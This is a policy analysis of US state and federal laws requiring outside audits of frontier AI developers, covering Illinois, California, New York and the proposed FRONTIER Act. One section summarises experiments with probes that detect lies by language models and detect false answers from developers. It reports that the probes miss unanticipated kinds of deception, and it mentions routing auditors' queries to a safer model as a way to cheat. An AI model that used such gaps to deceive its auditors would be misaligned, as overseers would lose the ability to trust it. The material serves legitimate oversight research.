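Larkspur could respond by testing its models properly, or it could remove the test from its framework. Removing the test would only require Larkspur to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, though it would not excuse the earlier violation. The main deterrent is the embarrassment of explaining publicly why it no longer tests for knowledge of biological weapons. This would deter Larkspur only if journalists, customers or officials read the explanation.

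Only the attorney general can sue for violations, so the audit duty would go unenforced if the office had other priorities. Civil penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each subsequent one. The act does not let the attorney general take a model off the market, a power the European Commission has. Private citizens cannot sue under the act, but it leaves their rights under existing law intact, so someone injured by a model could still bring a negligence claim. Cities may not regulate frontier models.

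The size of a penalty depends heavily on how a court counts violations, and the act does not define what counts as one violation. If Larkspur skips the same required test on four models, its lawyers will argue that this is one failure to follow the framework, with a maximum penalty of $1 million. The attorney general could count one violation per model and ask for $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other three, or $10 million in total. A court might also decide that a violation is "subsequent" only if it follows an earlier judgment, which would make the maximum $4 million.

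Daily penalties for violating the audit and framework requirements would be difficult to impose because that section sets no daily rate. A separate section sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for large developers that operate a frontier model in Illinois from January 2027 without a disclosure statement naming the company's owners and contacts. A court would probably treat the difference as deliberate. Attorney General Kwame Raoul acknowledged that "one could argue 3 million is not enough" and called the law a beginning step, according to CBS News' *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers*.

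### Staff and money

The emergency management agency charges each large developer a pro rata share of the cost of administering the act, and it can add any deficit from earlier years. The act does not appropriate money or specify a number of staff. If the agency spent $3 million a year on ten specialists and ten developers shared the cost equally, each would pay $300,000, which is small for a company with $500 million in revenue.

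Illinois could afford engineers, but the act does not require the agency to hire any. Most of the agency's listed tasks are administrative. It collects disclosure statements, reviews incident reports, receives the summaries on in-house models and, from 2029, writes a yearly report. It has no duty to review the audits. The attorney general would need technical experts to prove in court that a developer broke its framework, and the act does not make clear whether the fees can pay for them. Penalties go into an existing fund of the attorney general's office, but a new programme will have no penalty money for hiring until it collects its first fines.

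### The template shared with California and New York

Illinois took most of the act from two 2025 laws, California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. MultiState describes the definitions, duties and enforcement in the three laws as nearly identical. Dunne (2026), in an analysis for George Washington University, writes that the laws appear to be intended as a set, in which California covers transparency, New York adds an oversight office, and Illinois adds the audit.

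| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Normal deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower provisions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Must a federal substitute include audits? | No | No | Yes |

New York's legislature initially passed an audit requirement too. Negotiators removed it after months of talks heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* criticizes the amended law for leaving the use of outside assessors almost entirely to the developer.

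New York's law is stronger on rulemaking. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same maximum penalties as the Illinois act but creates an office for frontier AI within the Department of Financial Services. This office can write rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The Illinois act grants no general rulemaking power, so its agency may struggle to clarify terms such as "financial interest" before a dispute reaches court.

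Illinois will also accept compliance with federal rules in place of its own. The agency must designate any federal law, regulation or guidance document that has equivalent or stricter incident reporting, aims to reduce catastrophic risk in an equivalent way, and requires independent audits at least equivalent to the state's. A developer that declares that it intends to follow the designated rules then counts as complying with the Illinois act as far as it meets them, and breaking them violates state law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out that neither California nor New York requires the federal substitute to include audits. New York's version also excuses a developer only from the state's rules on incident reports. The Illinois clause covers only federal rules, so satisfying the European Commission does not count as complying with the Illinois act.

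### A national standard made by states

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, which passed the House 110 to 0 and received only five votes against it in the Senate. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, argues that states can create a national standard in practice by passing matching laws while Congress has none. He calls this strategy "reverse federalism". He lists independent audits among the elements the laws should share, although two of his three model states do not require them. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in matching laws, since they cost less to follow than conflicting ones.

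Dougherty reports that legislators estimate California, New York and Illinois have about 20 percent of the US population but 40 percent of the country's AI market. That market share is a good argument for the duties that all three states impose, because a developer is unlikely to write one safety framework for these states and another for Ohio. Mondaq notes that on the day the Illinois House passed the bill, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to fit all three laws.

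The 40 percent figure is less relevant to audits, because a developer that wanted to avoid them would only have to leave Illinois. But losing the state's customers would almost certainly cost a large developer more than an audit. The developer must also post the report on its website, where a buyer in Ohio can read it. One state's law may therefore be enough to produce audits for the whole country, unless Congress preempts it.

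Lehane also makes the main argument against relying on states, which is that testing frontier models requires expertise, resources and access to classified systems that no state can fully match. He wants the federal government to lead the testing and warns states against taking on highly technical reviews. His argument is persuasive for tests of whether a model can help build a weapon, where the relevant knowledge may be secret, but less persuasive against SB 315, which leaves the technical work to a private auditor. Illinois still needs staff who can interpret the reports and help persuade a judge. Two or three experienced engineers could do much of that work if the agency or the attorney general hires them before the first reports arrive.

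## California: standards and a registry for auditors

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate the people who audit AI systems, but neither requires developers to hire an auditor. Illinois, by contrast, will require audits from 2028 but has not set standards for the auditors.

California nearly began by requiring audits. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have made developers retain an outside auditor every year from January 2026. Governor Newsom vetoed it and convened a working group, whose report led to SB 53 in 2025. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of SB 53 describes it as narrower than SB 1047, with a "light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but it doesn't require an outside audit.

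Regulating auditors before requiring audits addresses TechNet's objection to the Illinois audits. But registered auditors will have few frontier clients until the legislature makes audits mandatory, and officials will have hardly any real audits to learn from when they write the rules.

### A register with few entry conditions

The Government Operations Agency administers both laws. Starting 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with the agency. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. A check on whether Larkspur followed its own framework would count, because SB 53 requires Larkspur to follow it. A test of whether Larkspur's model can help build a weapon probably would not count, so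 an evaluator such as METR could presumably keep testing models without registering.

To register, an auditor mostly has to disclose information: its contact details, its certifications, the California laws it audits under, a description of up to 500 words, and a standard procedure that names the standards it applies. The act does not require the agency to examine an applicant's competence before issuing a registration number.

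The rules on conduct are stricter. An auditor may not have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, although a reasonable audit fee doesn't count as one. It may not audit its own work, which would rule out a firm that had designed Larkspur's biological-weapons test. It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the developer on the matter under audit. People working on the audit may not negotiate for a job with the developer until the audit ends. An earlier version of the bill also banned them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, but the legislature removed that ban, so Larkspur can hire its lead auditor the day after the audit ends.

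The auditor's report must describe any deficiencies and, where appropriate, how to fix them. It must also state what the auditor could not assess and any material gaps in access. The report goes to the developer, and the act does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. In Illinois, the attorney general receives a redacted copy.

### A voluntary higher tier

SB 813 creates a second level of recognition, the independent verification organisation (IVO). The agency may give this status to an auditor that has shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI models and choosing methods to measure them. This work is closer to an adequacy assessment than to a compliance audit. The agency must publish the criteria by January 2028. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of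 interest, and has "no operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. An IVO may charge that company market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result.

The agency must also convene standards working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This brings in knowledge the state lacks. It also gives developers a say in the standards for their own auditors, though each has some reason to object to a standard that favours a competitor.

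CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes the laws as designed to stop AI companies from being solely responsible for evaluating their own technology. The laws can't do this alone, because under SB 813 no developer has to engage an IVO or undergo an audit. The bill does give developers a modest incentive to be audited. If someone sues Larkspur over harm from its model, an audit that followed one of the standards the agency has identified is relevant but not conclusive evidence.

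The original bill would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify models, as earlier versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. Courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. That would have given developers a strong reason to buy certificates and to look for the most lenient certifier. The legislature dropped the presumption, and later dropped a plan for a new state commission to designate the bodies.

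### What happens to a bad auditor

An auditor that breaches AB 1405 can be removed from the registry and referred to the attorney general or another authority. The agency must first give the auditor notice and a chance to correct the problem or contest the removal. The act sets no fine of its own, but removal is a serious penalty for a firm that depends on these audits for income, because it could no longer sell them in California.

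The act is weakest at detecting violations, because it lets the agency investigate after someone reports one but does not provide for routine inspections. Larkspur, which receives the audit report, has no reason to complain that its auditor was too lenient. A complaint would more likely come from the auditor's own employees, whom the act protects from retaliation when they report the auditor's breaches to the agency, the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner. Because this protection concerns misconduct by the auditor, it would not cover an employee whose only complaint was that Larkspur's model was dangerous.

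Licensed accounting firms that follow their profession's standards automatically satisfy the act's rules on independence and report contents, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. The board has experience disciplining auditors, but it will need outside help to judge whether an accountant should have noticed that a multiple-choice test was unsuitable.

The agency must write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation. These must take account of false statements, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses, departures from appropriate standards, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence. An IVO that lost its designation could apparently continue as an ordinary registered auditor unless the agency also removed it from the registry.

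The agency would need staff for this work, and it estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). Registration fees may cover the reasonable cost of the programme. If fifty auditors split $5 million equally, each would pay $100,000 a year, a trivial expense for a Big Four firm but a significant one for a small non-profit. The agency could charge less if the legislature made up the difference. The final SB 813 has no fee clause.

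### SB 53 after its first year

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, examines how California should implement SB 53. It describes a dilemma in which lawmakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting leaves the public exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Because developers know the most about their models, the law leaves them to design their own precautions and disclose the supporting evidence, while public bodies verify their claims.

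The report identifies several early decisions that will shape the law for years, including which companies it should cover, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how officials should sort incoming information about incidents. The level of detail matters most for audits. If California accepts vague frameworks now and requires audits later, auditors will have little to check companies against.

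Singer and his co-authors say that California still has to strengthen its system of evaluation and assessment and make sure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also want it to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The first two gaps are serious because the law is meant to combine trust with verification, and California has so far put less of the verification into practice. The breach of Hugging Face, for example, did not trigger a mandatory report.

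### What the governor's experts recommended

Newsom responded to that breach and similar incidents with an executive order on 18 September. The order brought some deadlines in the two auditor laws forward by about a year, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. It also gave a group of experts two months to recommend changes to state law.

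Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that California was considering whether frontier developers should have to host an independent verification organization (IVO) on site for regular audits and evaluations. The state was also considering whether developers' frameworks and risk assessments should be verified against standards that an IVO deems adequate, and whether outsiders should write developers' safety plans. Under AB 1405, an outsider who wrote a developer's plan could not then conduct a covered audit of it.

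The four experts reported in November. They departed from the order's framing of the question about standards, recommending that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards and that independent testing and verification be compulsory throughout training, development and deployment (Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). This arrangement is better because developers could otherwise choose the IVO with the easiest standards.

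They also want the state to license auditors and revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or expertise. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that they asked the state to consider assigning auditors to developers. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees, and the deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. Neither the governor's announcement nor CalMatters' list of the recommendations mentions on-site evaluators, even though the order had explicitly raised them.

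None of this is law. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. The new governor, Xavier Becerra, promised quick action on incident reporting and shutdown powers but did not mention audits in that statement. Congress could also pass the FRONTIER Act, which would create federal licences for IVOs, before California has designated any.

### A small pool of evaluators

Few people understand frontier AI safety well enough to audit it, and developers compete for them. Of the 18 writers and advisers named in *Trust but Verify*, one had joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third California's Office of Emergency Services by the time it was published. Tino Cuéllar, who joined Anthropic, is now its chief global affairs officer and welcomed the experts' recommendations on the company's behalf.

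A state could introduce compliance audits fairly soon and still be unable to staff every developer with embedded evaluators, as a calculation with invented staffing levels illustrates. Twelve companies had published frameworks by May 2025. If each needed a yearly compliance audit that took five specialists three months, the audits would require 180 person-months of work a year, or 15 people employed full time. Permanently embedding five evaluators at each company would require 60 people, 50% more than the EU's AI Office had working on AI safety.

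The shortage is also worse than a headcount suggests, because no single specialist covers the whole field. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues warn in guidelines for policymakers that AI evaluations can require experts in cybersecurity, privacy, mental health, bias and physical safety. They also want audits to examine the company's internal incentives, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Large firms can assemble such teams more easily than small non-profits can. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership on embedded evaluation with Accenture, a consulting firm.

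Evaluators also depend financially on the companies they evaluate. METR accepted $400,000 worth of free model use from OpenAI, or roughly $22,000 per researcher for each day on site, which is probably far more than their daily pay. An evaluator that had to buy this computing power would need a rich donor or have to do much less testing.

### What an auditor needs to see

Goyal and colleagues also used their simulated audits, in which a small neural network called a probe acts as the auditor, to measure how far queries and computing power can make up for limited access. The access, *ℓ*, ranged from the model's final output to its hidden layers, the intermediate calculations behind that output. The number of queries is *n*, and the probe's size, *p*, represents the auditor's computing power.

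For every combination, the researchers trained the probe 64 times and plotted its best score, *P(ℓ, n, p)*. They then drew contour lines through combinations with equal scores. If a line connects high access and few queries with low access and many queries, the auditor can trade one for the other. If it runs parallel to the access axis, extra access doesn't improve the audit.

| Audit task | Models audited | Queries | Can more queries replace access? |
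|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | Mostly, since access adds little |
| Detect a developer that substitutes a false answer | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | No |
| Detect lies by a language model | 4 language models | 100 to 3,000 per model | In part, and fully on one model |

In the first task, the probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. More access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, on a scale where the gap runs from 0 to 1. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs, so an auditor with enough outputs can measure it directly.

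The second task simulated a dishonest developer that answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers scored the probe by how well it separated false answers from honest ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With access to only the final prediction, the probe scored about 0.5, however many queries it had. Access to the model's raw numerical score added 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the one nearest the input added 0.05. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data hardly helped.

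Lie detection had a more useful trade-off between transcripts and hidden layers. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. Deeper layers each added 0.01 or less. Results also varied by model. With the reply text alone, the score was 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma, so a legislature that set the required access by testing one model could get it wrong for another.

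Each classifier in the first two tasks had five inputs, three hidden layers and fewer than 900 parameters, while the largest language model in the third task has 72 billion. The coin-toss result may also depend on the classifiers' yes-or-no answers, which contain no trace of the question, whereas a reader can usually tell when a written reply answers the wrong question. If Larkspur wanted to cheat, it would more likely send the auditor's questions to a safer model, which the experiments did not test.

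The third task used realistic models but artificial lies, which the models told because they were instructed to. The probe's average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on types of lie absent from its training data, and on one type it was close to chance. More training data often made this slightly worse. An auditor with full access could therefore still miss a kind of deception that nobody had anticipated. The experiments also left out documents, logs and interviews, on which a compliance audit mostly depends.

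Neither California law gives an auditor a right to access, queries or computing power. AB 1405 requires an auditor to report gaps in access, but Larkspur decides by contract what the auditor sees. If the legislature follows the experts' advice and makes testing compulsory, it will have to specify all three together.

### Evaluators inside the company

Supporters of embedding evaluators argue that outsiders see too little. In September 2026, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking developers to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff. The signatories also wanted evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. Unlike an evaluator with only a remote connection to the model, one on site can read internal logs, talk to engineers and notice if staff ignore the framework.

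The objection is that evaluators who depend on a company for access become careful. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member who wrote AB 1405, says evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the developers. Both favour outside evaluation, which makes their statements more credible, but the statements describe pressure and do not establish that any evaluator changed a finding.

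Goyal and colleagues' results weaken part of the case for embedding auditors. Most of the gain in lie detection came from a single hidden layer, which Larkspur could provide through a secure remote connection, so testing a model may not require auditors to be permanently on site. Examining how the company works probably does require them to be there for at least some weeks. METR's researchers learned more when OpenAI invited them back.

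Who can replace evaluators also matters more than where they work. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares the current arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. If the state also assigned evaluators, one could work inside Larkspur without depending on Larkspur for its next contract. The Indian state of Gujarat tested a similar change with pollution auditors.

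O'Shaughnessy says that when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law, organisations tend to do the minimum and assessors find it harder to persuade them to make deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can prevent tests that are only for show. How well compulsory audits work depends largely on how high the legal minimum is, and California has not yet set one.

SB 813 could make it harder to embed evaluators in AI companies. An evaluator who uses Larkspur's desks, computers and free credits may not meet the criterion of having no operational dependence on the company. If the agency reads that criterion strictly, it would have to refuse IVO status to the evaluators with the best access, unless someone other than the developer paid for the computing power.

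## The FRONTIER Act: federal licensing of auditors and limits on the states

California will recognise independent verification organisations (IVOs) but does not require developers to hire one. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a federal bill, would require the very largest developers to hire an IVO and would bar states from imposing their own audits. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026.

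The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that the two released in June. That draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to undergo an audit by a licensed auditor every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The audit requirement and the limits on state law would both have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. The FRONTIER Act has no expiry date, and it would also create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to run the system.

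Congress has not passed the bill. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. On 19 November Trahan outlined a revised version but did not release its text, so the July text is still the only complete one. If the bill is still pending when the new Congress meets in January, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

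### Two tiers of developer

The bill sorts developers by how much they spend on AI and how much they earn. Both figures cover the preceding 36 months and include affiliated companies.

| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Outside checks | Yearly compliance audit | Yearly compliance audit and continuing adequacy assessment |
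| Who does them | Any competent third party | Any competent third party for the audit, a licensed IVO for the assessment |

A spending test makes sense because a company can train a dangerous model long before it has many customers. But a developer must pass both tests to count as large, so one that had raised billions from investors and sold nothing would need no audit, however capable its models were.

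The compliance audit closely follows the one in Illinois, and the developer would again choose its auditor, who would not need a licence. But the FRONTIER Act would give the auditor a right to question staff and examine systems as well as read documents. Larkspur would also have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of any report it published with redactions. In Illinois, the state may never see the removed text.

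### One assessment, day by day

An IVO would assess a very large developer continuously and report at least every six months, or more often if it thought the risks required it. The assessment would cover models the developer uses in-house as well as those it sells.

Suppose Larkspur is in the upper tier. On 1 March its IVO reports that 200 multiple-choice questions cannot show whether a model could coach an amateur through laboratory work, and recommends a supervised trial with volunteers. The IVO must send this report to Larkspur and the Under Secretary at the same time, so Larkspur cannot press the IVO to soften it before the regulator reads it.

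Larkspur has until 15 March to tell the IVO what it has done or intends to do. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate. By 31 March, Larkspur must send the Under Secretary a post-assessment report containing its safety framework, the main findings and the IVO's opinion. By the same day it must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the original report.

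If new information undermines an earlier conclusion, the IVO must send a supplemental report, and the deadlines become shorter.

| Step | Regular report | Supplemental report |
|---|---|---|
| IVO reports to the developer and the Under Secretary | At least every six months | Within 7 days of concluding that an earlier finding no longer holds |
| Developer describes its response to the IVO | Within 14 days | Within 7 days |
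| IVO gives its opinion on the response | Within 7 more days | Within 7 more days |
| Developer sends the response and opinion to the Under Secretary | By day 30 | By day 21 |
| Developer publishes a redacted copy | By day 30 | No duty to publish |

The Under Secretary may also order an ad hoc assessment at any time, for example to repeat a doubtful finding or to check what changed after a serious incident. If an IVO concludes that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

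Officials who suspect that Larkspur has redacted too much of an assessment report can ask the Under Secretary to compare the redacted and unredacted versions and rule within 30 days. This improves on the Illinois procedure, but the duty to publish covers only the regular report. Readers would learn on 31 March that the IVO had recommended a trial with volunteers, but not whether Larkspur had agreed to run one.

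### If the developer ignores the assessor

Larkspur might reply that it will add fifty harder questions but run no trial. If the IVO calls this inadequate and Larkspur forwards that opinion to the Under Secretary on time, Larkspur has probably done nothing the bill would fine, because the penalty clause for assessments does not mention failing to carry out the corrections. The clause allows fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, denying it access, missing a reporting or publication duty, or making a material misrepresentation in a post-assessment report.

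A government lawyer could argue that it covers them indirectly. One subsection on the penalty list refers to "corrective action obligations", which suggests the drafters thought they had created some. But the only obligation the bill spells out is to describe the planned actions, and a court would probably hesitate to fine a company for breaking a duty the statute never states.

Later regulations might require developers to take corrective action. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but that phrase appears in a list of rules for licensing IVOs, so it may refer only to corrections by the IVO. Even if the phrase also covers developers, the penalty clause does not apply to breaches of the regulations.

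For now, Larkspur would be safer refusing the trial openly than promising one it did not intend to run, because a false promise could count as a misrepresentation. The Under Secretary could respond by adding such trials to the minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Larkspur would then have to include a trial in its framework and carry it out, under a separate part of the bill that also allows daily fines.

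The Secretary of Commerce could go further and issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the model's development, sale or in-house use. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination and lasts at most 45 days. A final order requires written findings, lasts 90 days and is renewable. But both require an imminent catastrophic risk, and a weak test is hardly proof of one, since it only means that Larkspur doesn't know what its model can do.

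Congress could close this gap by requiring developers to carry out an IVO's corrections unless the Under Secretary excuses them. The appeal to an official would matter because IVOs can be wrong and, without it, a private body's advice would have the force of law.

The penalty list also omits the duties to keep records and to show the Under Secretary the unredacted assessment, although the US Attorney General could still ask a court to enforce them. The list does include the subsection that lets state attorneys general sign up for reports, which looks like a drafting error because a developer can hardly violate that subsection.

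### Licences and lawsuits

An organisation that wants to become an IVO must submit a plan describing its tests, its procedure for prescribing corrections, its subcontractors and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. The Under Secretary's staff would therefore have to judge methods that competent assessors disagree about, although they could consult expert panels.

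The bill leaves most of the conflict-of-interest rules to regulations. Larkspur would still pick its IVO. The bill bars compliance auditors from accepting fees that depend on the result but does not do the same for IVOs, so the regulations would have to add that ban.

The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if the IVO misled the government in its plan, lost its independence or let its methods become obsolete. The Under Secretary must also revoke the licence if a model that the IVO verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO shows that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction, and that the developer's failure to act was to blame.

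This rule gives an IVO a reason to be strict, which could offset its wish to please a client. It might also encourage defensive reports that list every conceivable weakness and bury the important ones. Because the bill sets no fine for IVOs, the Under Secretary might have to choose between closing a careless one and doing very little. If only two or three IVOs existed, closing one would leave its clients with only one or two others to choose from.

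Lawsuits would add little pressure on IVOs. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Someone who lost only property, such as a house or a business, could not sue the IVO. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects the makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products.

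Some protection is reasonable because a single catastrophe could cause more than $1 billion in damage, which no non-profit evaluator could pay or easily insure against. But the bill protects a negligent IVO as fully as a careful one. A cap on damages would have kept some of the deterrent without bankrupting every evaluator that made a mistake.

### A slow start and a one-way threshold

The compliance audits would begin a year after enactment, and the assessments would begin a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO that has room for a client. If Congress passed the bill on 1 July 2027, the licensing rules would be due in late December. If the first such IVO received its licence in March 2028, very large developers would have until March 2029 to hire an IVO, and the first report might arrive that September.

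The bill sets no deadline for the first licence. An Under Secretary who was short of staff, or who disliked the law, could postpone the assessments indefinitely by finding every applicant's plan inadequate. Conversely, licensing one IVO with room for a single client would start the compliance period for every very large developer. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report yearly on whether there are enough IVOs and how independent they are.

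A lack of funding could also cause delay. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that the June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that was to supervise the auditors. The FRONTIER Act authorises no sum for the Under Secretary's licensing work, and its fees on developers pay only for keeping a register of developers.

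The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but could not lower them. But the bill directs the Under Secretary to consider improvements in algorithms and hardware, which let developers reach a given level of ability with less computing power. If a new method halved the computing power needed for a dangerous model, it would make sense to lower the threshold, and only Congress could do that.

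### Sharing the lawsuits with the states

State attorneys general could opt in to receive assessment reports and could sue developers for penalties or a court order, though they would normally have to notify the federal government first. Under the Act, the Illinois attorney general could seek up to $1 million for each day of a violation. For a long violation, the total would be far more than the state's own law clearly allows.

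The federal government would have priority, however. If the US Attorney General sued first, no state could bring a case over the same violation while the federal case was pending. If a state sued first and the federal government followed, the court would have to pause the state's case on any violations both cases covered. The state could resume only if a court dismissed the federal case without a binding decision on the merits.

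This arrangement prevents two governments from collecting separate fines for the same conduct and lets a state act when the federal government does not. But a federal administration that wanted to protect Larkspur could take over the dispute and settle it for a small sum. If the settlement ended in a binding judgment, the state could not resume its case.

### What would be left of the Illinois audits

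Section 9 would forbid states to "adopt or enforce" any law imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and apply general laws such as those on fraud.

The word "new" is ambiguous. Illinois could argue that its audit duty is not new because it became law before the federal bill did. A developer would answer that a ban on enforcing laws, as well as on adopting them, must cover some that already exist. The sponsors evidently intended the second reading. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the Illinois law, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as examples of what the section targets. A court might consult that summary but would not have to follow it.

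If the sponsors' reading prevailed, Illinois would lose its audits before federal ones replaced them, because Section 9 has no delayed start. If Congress passed the bill in December 2027, the state's audit duty would be cancelled weeks before it was due to begin on 1 January 2028, and developers would have until December 2028 to hire a federally licensed auditor. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping state audits in force until the federal ones began.

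California's registry might survive the Act, because it puts duties on auditors and section 9 protects only developers. But the state could not follow the recommendation of the governor's experts to make testing compulsory.

### Floor or ceiling

Supporters of preemption argue that a developer can more easily follow one demanding rule than fifty different ones. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, welcomed uniform standards in place of a "fifty-state patchwork", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, 2026). MeriTalk reports that Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warned in June that a patchwork could make the United States fall behind China.

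The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035 (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that the group assumes would follow. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it is a poor guide to the cost of auditing a few frontier developers.

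For those developers, the patchwork is still mostly hypothetical, because only Illinois requires an audit, and it would accept an equivalent federal one instead. The better argument for uniformity is that ten states might eventually each send a different auditor, losing the efficiencies in expertise and security that the EU gets from a single supervisor.

Opponents reply that states have often acted when Congress did not. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called state lawmakers a "backstop" for holding technology companies to account. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, another advocacy group, said the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the draft's three-year freeze.

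The dispute does not follow party lines. One signatory was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose own bill on frontier developers failed after the Republican White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

The opponents have the stronger case against the July text. Commerce could delay the assessments but not lower the thresholds, and states would have no power to fill the resulting gap. A single federal rule would be easier to defend if it set a firm starting date and let Commerce lower the thresholds as well as raise them.

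Trahan's November outline would instead turn section 9 into a floor, so that state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force. Developers would then lose much of the uniformity they wanted. Courts would also have to decide which laws count as more protective. A state law that required audits every three months but let the developer's former employees conduct them would be stricter on frequency but weaker on independence.

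Obernolte has not endorsed the changes, and Trahan may proceed without him, according to Politico reporting summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Ted Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, is drafting a separate bill on testing and audits, and he would also reject a federal ceiling (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

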